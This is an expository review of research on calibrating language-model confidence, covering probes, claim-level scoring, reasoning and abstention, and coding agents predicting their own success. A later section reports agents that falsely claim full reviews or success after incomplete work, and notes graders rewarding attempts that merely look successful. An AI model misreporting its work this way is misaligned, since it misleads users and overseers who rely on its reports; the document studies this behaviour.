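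Some failures come from reading the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. It classified negated statements almost perfectly backwards between layers 4 and 10, but well in the middle layers. Model size may matter too. In tests by Cencerrado and colleagues, directions from the 70-billion-parameter model transferred between more pairs of datasets than directions from smaller models.

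### Correctness or the model's opinion

Even if a probe transfers, it may detect whether the model would endorse an answer rather than whether the answer is correct, because models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by asking four models whether they believed their own answers, then selecting the right answers they confidently rejected and the wrong answers they confidently endorsed.

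Probes trained only on correctness labels tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. This happened in all four models, whether the probes were trained on mathematics and tested on film trivia or the reverse. Lu then estimated one direction for the model's judgment and another for correctness. In the other subject, the judgment direction predicted the model's judgment with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

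The low figures suggest that a transferable probe is most useful for catching errors the model would identify if asked, and least useful for catching wrong answers it confidently judges correct. They don't mean that probes usually rank answers backwards, because Lu chose only cases where the model's opinion was wrong.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a model has private information about its own reliability. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the models were given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When they were also given the answer, Qwen predicted both models' success more accurately than Llama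 did, probably because it had learned more of the right answers.

Yang and colleagues found that a trained model's decisions to attempt a problem matched its own abilities better than they matched an unrelated model's. The model could have learned what it was good at from the record of its successes and failures used in training, and another model could learn the same thing about it from that record.

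Xiao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and trained a predictor on the records of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record (AUROC 0.87 against 0.84). This shows that much of what predicts a model's errors is common to many models. It does not show that other models' records are as useful as a model's own, because the shared predictor had about eight times as many examples.

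The shared predictor's ranking also transferred from MMLU to TriviaQA, where its AUROC of 0.90 matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Its ECE was higher than that predictor's (0.105 versus 0.023), but recalibration with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced it to 0.031. As in many of the experiments on short questions, the ranking transferred better than the level of confidence.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. Models of similar size succeed or fail together on about three quarters or more of questions, so one model's activations can predict another's success without containing anything about the other model. They trained question-only probes on full datasets, then compared them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes reading a model's own activations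 did about 5% better than probes reading the other model's, across all three models and three datasets, but they had no advantage on mathematics.

The advantage on factual questions grew in later layers, which fits the idea that a model has some private evidence of whether it has retrieved a fact. But any competent reader can see how difficult a mathematics problem is. A model may therefore have more private information on factual questions, where developers most often train confidence, than on tasks that require long calculation.

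### What stated confidence leaves out

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked whether probes contain information that a model's stated confidence omits. They trained probes on activations from a model's reasoning as it forecast news events, and tested them on other forecasts. Separately, they trained probes on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on problems from other contests, the AIME and AMC. The table compares the probes with stated confidence on forecasts, and with the best other measure on mathematics.

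| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B with calibration training, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

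The probe's lower ECE on forecasts is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The probe was trained on thousands of graded forecasts, so it learned the base rate, while the model's stated confidence was never adjusted in this way. Recalibrating the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap. AUROC is unaffected by the overall level of confidence. By that measure, the probe did no better than stated confidence for Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained to forecast, but it ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did for the two general-purpose GLM models.

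Of those two gains, only the one for GLM-4.5-Air is secure. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning that the probe read, and when Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, its gain fell to 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a gain of 0.11.

On mathematics, the probes ranked answers better than token probabilities, even after calibration training. In the trained model, however, recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. The test problems came from unfamiliar contests but were still mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that a signal learned on forecasts works on mathematics. The forecasting probe became less accurate even when moved to a different news source. For Eternis-Forecaster, its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.14 on questions from Al Jazeera.

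### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. For some kinds of error, the probe's choices were 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's usual answers. The activations contained information that distinguished the right answer from the others, even though the model often gave a wrong one.

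Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it affects behaviour. When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along the task-specific directions they had found, the model favoured correct answers more strongly, while shifts along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be readable by an outside classifier but play no part in how the model answers. Kumaran and colleagues, however, found that changing Gemma's internal confidence sharply altered how often it abstained. They tested this on factual questions, so it remains unclear whether the same signal governs abstention on other tasks.

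### Where calibration training acts

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internals of models before and after training. One model was trained to state its confidence at the end of its response, using a reward mathematically identical to RLCR's. On factual questions, its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

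Almost all of the difference between the two versions' token predictions was at the digits of the confidence figure, and predictions for the reasoning tokens hardly changed. The overall arrangement of activations at the confidence figure also stayed nearly the same in every layer. This suggests that training mostly taught the model to convert information it already had into a number. Damani and colleagues' results with RLCR suggest the same.

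Training did more than shift the model's overall level of confidence. Rescaling the original model's confidence still left more than half of its wrong answers above 50% confidence, compared with 3.2% after training.

Guo and colleagues trained another version to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The training also changed the model's predictions for the tokens around the marker and its activations in later layers. Teaching a model to recognize an uncertain step while reasoning therefore seems to require deeper changes than teaching it to give a numerical confidence for a finished answer.

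If confidence training mainly teaches a model to convert information into a confidence score, its transfer depends on what information the model can use. A linear probe applies the same weights to every task, but a model can reread its answer, check a calculation and write about its doubts before giving a score. This may be why RLCR training on HotpotQA improved the ranking of answers on GSM8K, while question-only probes trained on trivia performed close to chance there. The two experiments used different models and judged answers at different times, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a probe's failure to transfer does not mean a model's trained confidence reports will fail on the same task.

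## Long reasoning and answers made of many claims

A short answer is usually either right or wrong, but a long one is often a mixture. A model that writes a biography may get the birthplace and career right but invent a prize. A single confidence score for the whole text doesn't help a reader find the false detail, and refusing to answer withholds the true ones too. Researchers therefore judge long answers claim by claim, where a claim is a short statement that can be checked on its own.

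### Why long answers are rarely free of errors

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 90%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure that every claim was true would abstain here, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be true.

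Errors in real answers often occur together. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model has confused its subject with a namesake, which makes every claim false, and that each claim is otherwise about 99% likely to be true. Each claim still has a 95% chance of being true overall, but the chance that all 20 are true rises to 78%. One error can also rule out others. If exactly one of the 20 claims is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, every claim again has a 95% chance of being true, but the answer is never fully correct. Depending on how the errors are related, the chance of a fully correct answer can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, even though the expected number of false claims is always one.

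A reader who has calibrated confidence for each claim can estimate how many errors an answer contains, but not how likely it is to contain none. The same applies to the steps of an agent's task, where an early error can also cause errors in later steps.

### Confidence for each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They scored sentences because splitting text into separate claims usually takes another model and more computation. For testing, GPT-4o checked each sentence against Wikipedia or search results and rated its accuracy on the same scale, since a sentence can be partly right. On a sample of 312 sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human annotators' ratings.

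In the reinforcement learning version, a copy of the original model marked the sentences with the evidence in front of it. If *c* is the stated confidence and *f* the mark, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward rises with

*f* ln *c* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *c*).

For a false sentence, the log score is −0.7 at 50% confidence and −2.3 at 90%, so the most confident errors receive the largest penalties. A log score can also reward deliberately false sentences given a confidence of 0, as happened in some experiments by Tan and colleagues. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the trained model's answers were about as long and as accurate as the original model's.

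To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues had each one score the same answers sentence by sentence. Training used WildHallu, a collection of topics from real chatbot conversations, and one of the other test sets consisted of requests for biographies. The table gives a version of ECE that allows for partly right sentences. It also gives the rank correlation between scores and marks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

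| Source of scores | ECE, WildHallu | Rank correlation, WildHallu | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning to imitate the marks | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

The untrained model has a good ECE on WildHallu even though its scores barely distinguish true sentences from false ones, the same problem as with short questions. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, and the improvement carried over to biographies. But the trained model's scores ranked sentences no better than agreement among samples did. Its confidence levels were more accurate, though recalibrating the agreement scores might have made them more accurate too. It was also about 20 times faster. Averaging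 agreement scores with those of another trained version raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so each probably contains some information that the other lacks.

### Transfer between long and short answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on TriviaQA, although none had been trained on short questions. They compared the models with an earlier method that other researchers had trained on TriviaQA.

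| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Long answers, imitating marks | 0.020 | 0.56 |
| Long answers, reinforcement learning | 0.063 | 0.69 |
| Long answers, choosing between right and wrong scores | 0.069 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.86 |

The model that imitated marks did as well as the TriviaQA-trained model on ECE, but its AUROC was only slightly better than guessing. The best of the other models gained a little over half as much AUROC as the TriviaQA model did. Some of the shortfall may be due to having less training data, because the TriviaQA model had 174,000 examples and the others had about 5,600.

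Transfer from short questions to long answers matters more in practice, but the evidence for it is thinner. *UNCLE* (2025) pairs short questions with requests for long answers about the same facts, then measures the share of facts on which a model expresses doubt in both formats. For a Llama 3 model, training only on short questions raised this share from 0.1% to 40.1%, and training on both formats raised it to 54.6%. The same kind of short-question training had little effect on a Mistral model's long answers, and its share was only 0.6%. A model could reach a high share by doubting the wrong facts.

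Newer models can do fairly well on both short questions and answers made of many claims without special training. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence on 99 TriviaQA questions and found an AUROC of 0.96. They then had it write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. The AUROC fell to 0.88, and confidence averaged 92% for true claims and 83% for false ones. Only five claims were clearly false, so the drop could easily be chance.

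The number of false claims was so small partly because Meyer and colleagues checked the marking by hand. Claude Sonnet 5, using each person's Wikipedia article, had marked 20 claims as false, but 15 of them turned out to be true or impossible to decide from the article. When a marker wrongly rejects a true claim made with high confidence, the model that made it looks overconfident. Training on such marks would teach that model to be less confident in claims it gets right.

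### Leaving out what the model doubts

A reader of a long answer may not want to sort through dozens of confidence scores. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents Calibration-Aware Generation, which trains a model to use its uncertainty to select what to include.

The model first reasons and answers as usual. A program then splits each step of the reasoning into claims, searches the web for evidence and calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports. Steps with a high enough share get the label "reliable", and the rest get "unreliable". As with short answers, the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only facts from the reliable steps. Finally, the model learns from about 5,000 such examples to write the reasoning, the labels and the filtered answer by itself. Smaller models get a further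 round of training guided by a larger model.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks: AlpacaFact (general factual requests), Biography (public figures), FactBench (difficult prompts from chatbot conversations), Factory (difficult prompts checked by people) and FAVA (questions that need information from several sources). They scored answers with VeriScore, which combines *factuality*, the share of claims that evidence supports, with *helpfulness*, the number of supported claims relative to a target. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B.

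| Version | Factuality | Helpfulness | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Trained to abstain | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| Best reinforcement learning baseline | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

Abstention did badly partly because of the scoring. An answer with no supported claims gets zero, so a refusal scores the same as an answer made entirely of false claims. The low factuality figure therefore doesn't mean the abstaining model wrote more false claims. But since almost two thirds of the original model's claims were supported, refusing whole answers probably discarded a lot of correct information.

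Reinforcement learning raised the score by making answers more complete, but not more factual. Calibration-Aware Generation improved both completeness and factuality for this model. For other models, the filtering reduced helpfulness. Before the extra round of training, Qwen3-8B's factuality rose by 10.6 points but its helpfulness fell by 6.4, so it had left out some true claims along with the false ones.

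The labels account for only part of the benefit. When Luo and colleagues removed them and trained Llama only on the filtered answers, its average score rose by 6.3 points to 67.8, compared with a gain of 10.3 points with labels. Qwen3-14B gained 2.3 points without labels and 5.6 with them. A model can apparently learn to leave out risky material without saying which parts of its reasoning it doubts. But the labels do affect what it writes. Answers became shorter when the researchers changed "reliable" labels to "unreliable", and longer when they did the opposite.

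### How reasoning inflates the probability of an answer

Long reasoning often leads to a short answer, so there is only one result to judge, but the reasoning changes what the model's probabilities mean. Each token a language model writes depends on everything before it. If the model writes halfway through a problem that the total is 42, it is mostly copying when it gives "42" as the final answer. That token may have a probability of 99% even if the calculation was wrong, because the probability measures how likely the model is to repeat its conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be correct.

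Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in six of ten attempts and to 48 in the other four, and that in each attempt the model then states the answer it reached with 99% probability. Across attempts, the probability of 42 is about 60%. But the final answer tokens in any single attempt have a probability of 99%, because the uncertainty was about which line of reasoning the model would follow.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained two Qwen models on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, both models answered about 47% of questions correctly. The probabilities of their final answers had an ECE of 0.47 and 0.45, consistent with an average probability above 90%, and an AUROC of 0.51 and 0.50, about chance. On mathematics, the AUROC was better, at 0.60 and 0.76. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, however, token probabilities remained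 somewhat informative on unfamiliar questions.

As a remedy, Lee and Lee have the model state one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. The reward for a right answer falls as the two figures move apart, and a wrong answer brings an extra penalty if confidence in the reasoning was high. Compared with RLCR, this lowered ECE outside mathematics from 0.20 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for the other. AUROC stayed at 0.54 for the first and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for the second, so most of the improvement was in the overall level of confidence rather than in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

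### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason can also make it less likely to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some depend on opinion and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as abstaining, including a request for the weight. A small Llama model judged the replies, and its judgments were correct for about 88% of the replies that people had also marked.

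The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even though it made answers to other questions more accurate. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train these models on most. In another family of models, which the researchers tested at successive stages of training, abstention fell after RLVR, as one would expect from a reward that encourages guessing.

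When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy increased, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. Similar tests of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing a detail missing from the question. Those doubts were an imprecise sign that a question had no answer, because counting them as abstentions also flagged more answerable questions.

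Tests on newer models show much the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on questions from AbstentionBench and another collection. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than people did. These models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

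*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested leading models on instructions for robots, some of which were impossible or ambiguous. Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less often, and larger versions did little better than smaller ones. The paper suggests that extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to construct a plausible workaround.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they abstain, whether or not a question calls for it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with another wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. High abstention in these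 models therefore mostly reflects general caution.

### When reasoning improves confidence

Other experiments favour reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions, and found the reasoning model better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.08 for the ordinary version, and an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.68. On another factual dataset, its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower than the ordinary version's, but its ECE and AUROC were still better, so greater accuracy can't explain the difference.

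To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked for its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without explicit discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.84 |
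| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Considering alternative answers mattered most. In one case, the model's confidence that the answer was Cleisthenes fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Removing expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident but improved how well its confidence ranked its answers, so those phrases mainly affected the level of confidence. Adding "Wait" to the end of the model's reasoning to make it continue did not reliably help.

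The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why these results look so different from those on AbstentionBench. The choice of models doesn't explain it, since both studies included Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as an ordinary model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues asked questions that had answers and required a confidence figure with each one, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked questions that had no definite answer and checked whether the model declined without being told to. A model's reasoning can show that an answer is doubtful, and the model can report 60% confidence when asked but still give the answer without warning when not asked. In the terms used for short questions, reasoning can improve the signal and the report while reasoning training makes the decision rule worse. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often when Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions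 describing when to abstain.

The training reward seems to affect abstention more than the length of the reasoning does. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One reward gave credit for correct answers and correct abstentions, and another also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had detected missing information. Both increased abstention and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The second shortened the reasoning by 44%, but the first left it almost as long as before, so models can reason at length and still abstain if training rewards abstention.

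However, the practice and test questions came from the same two collections, so the models may have learned to recognize how those collections phrase unanswerable questions. This happened in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), where models learned to abstain on questions about what a robot could see. They scored almost as well without the images.

Training a model to reason also doesn't guarantee better stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward only for correctness. On TriviaQA, its ECE rose from 0.37 to 0.43, while its AUROC stayed near 0.5. The models that benefited in Yoon and colleagues' work were larger and had learned to consider alternatives.

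Reasoning also helps little when the model lacks the necessary facts. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, and recent reasoning models judged only 48.7% of the statements correctly. A system that could search for evidence got 89.3% right.

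## Agents that judge their own success

Tools let a model look up facts and check its own work, but they also change what a confidence estimate has to predict. For a trivia question, the estimate only has to predict whether one answer is correct. An agent asked to fix a bug may read dozens of files, edit several and run commands, and its user wants to know whether this whole sequence, called a *trajectory*, will end in a working fix.

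Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity an agent should estimate as

*P*(success at the task | the information available so far).

Asking an agent to predict whether it will succeed extends the question-only predictions of Kadavath and colleagues to long tasks. Before the agent starts work, its estimate has to allow for steps it hasn't chosen yet, what its tools will return, and early errors that spoil later steps. Judging each step correctly isn't enough to predict the outcome, because a failed attempt can include sensible steps and an agent can recover from a bad one. But the agent also gets evidence as it works, such as error messages, so its estimates should improve.

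### Estimates before, during and after a task

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, taking up to about 15 minutes per attempt. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. It could read files but couldn't run code to test the solution.

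The second agent made estimates before the attempt, with only the task and the original files, and afterward, with the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) as well. In another version, it was prompted to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

| Model and success rate | Estimate made | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
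| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

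All the average predictions were far above the models' actual success rates. After seeing the finished patch, Gemini predicted a 77% chance of success on average, but it succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Its estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with task difficulty. Even the three models' best Brier scores (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26) were worse than they would have got by always predicting their own success rates (0.23, 0.17 and 0.20).

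Seeing the patch did not help the models separate successes from failures. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three, although no difference was statistically significant, with only 22 to 35 successes per model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from what made the task hard. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't be sure of the exact name of a setting. It estimated 82% after seeing a tidy-looking patch that in fact failed.

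Agreement between models was a poor guide to whether their predictions were right. Before the attempts, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

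The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Confidence fell as the work went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell in successful and failed attempts alike, so the drop was not a useful sign that an attempt was going wrong. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these estimates, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its calibration improved because its confidence fell overall, not because it got better at telling successes from failures. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

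Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for every model, but for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). This was another level shift, and rescaling its ordinary estimates gave a much lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30). Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches (18 and 16 points) than on successful ones (5 and 8 points), which suggests that the search turned up real evidence, though these differences were not statistically significant either. In one case, a one-line fix to a library catalogue looked complete, and the ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding review found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail.

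### Reports of work the agent did not do

Developers have since released newer models. Several tests of these models look at what agents write when they finish, without asking for a probability.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers then checked the record of each agent's tool calls, counting a file as touched if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

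By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared the reports from those runs with the files the agents had opened. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Runs with all files touched | Incomplete runs: claimed full review | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
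| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that reported a gap missed 77%, but the user knew the review was incomplete.

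This failure differs from the one Kaddour and colleagues measured. Nobody can be sure whether a complicated patch will pass hidden tests, but an agent's own record shows which files it opened, so the problem lies in what it reports. That record may be incomplete when the agent delegates work to *subagents*, helper agents whose summaries may not list what they read. Requiring six models to use subagents led to more reviews that covered every file, but 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews still concealed the gap.

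The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues refined the jobs by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. But the same kind of error appears in benchmarks of other work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of a database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents tended to claim success after very little exploration. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents to specification, and both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work when their own records showed otherwise.

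One cause may be that agents get much more feedback about whether their code runs than about whether it does the right thing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked in a company's business software and almost always reported success. The software rejected badly formed requests, but it couldn't detect that the agent had invented a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge. Coding practice may teach a model to treat a task as finished once the program runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) warns human users against the same mistake, because the share of tasks on which an agent submits a patch doesn't track the share it fixes.

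Training can also reward false reports directly. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Yet its three later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If those models had the same training, its benefits did not extend from impossible tasks to long but feasible ones.

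Developers' own measurements can look much better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of its coding work at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in the file reviews, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete runs. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things, but a low rate on one kind of report evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

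### Search engines and code interpreters

Which tool an agent uses also seems to affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One answered without tools, another was given a prompt explaining how to use them, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning to use them well. The researchers averaged each version's stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong.

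| Questions | Tool | Without tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for the answer. But code that runs can also give a model false confidence, as happened with the business-software agent.

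The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. A fairer test would offer both tools for the same questions. Even the lowest confidence in the table is about 87%, for answers that were all wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and letting the agents search a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They started with RLCR's reward, which is zero for any answer stated with 0% confidence, right or wrong. This reward had done little harm to accuracy when Damani and colleagues trained a model without tools. Here, the 3-billion-parameter agent got only 22% of Natural Questions right, compared with 43% for an agent rewarded only for correctness. The RLCR agent's ECE was an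 excellent 0.09. Models that learned to give up and say so showed the same pattern of low accuracy and good calibration.

Their solution separates right from wrong answers more firmly. If *q* is the stated confidence, a right answer earns

1 + *a*(1 − (1 − *q*)²)

and a wrong one loses *bq*², where *a* and *b* are positive weights. Any right answer now earns at least one point more than any wrong one, so giving up never pays better than succeeding. The table compares agents trained with this reward and agents trained for correctness alone, using a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that neither had seen.

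| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, new reward | ECE, correctness only | ECE, new reward | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 40.9% | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
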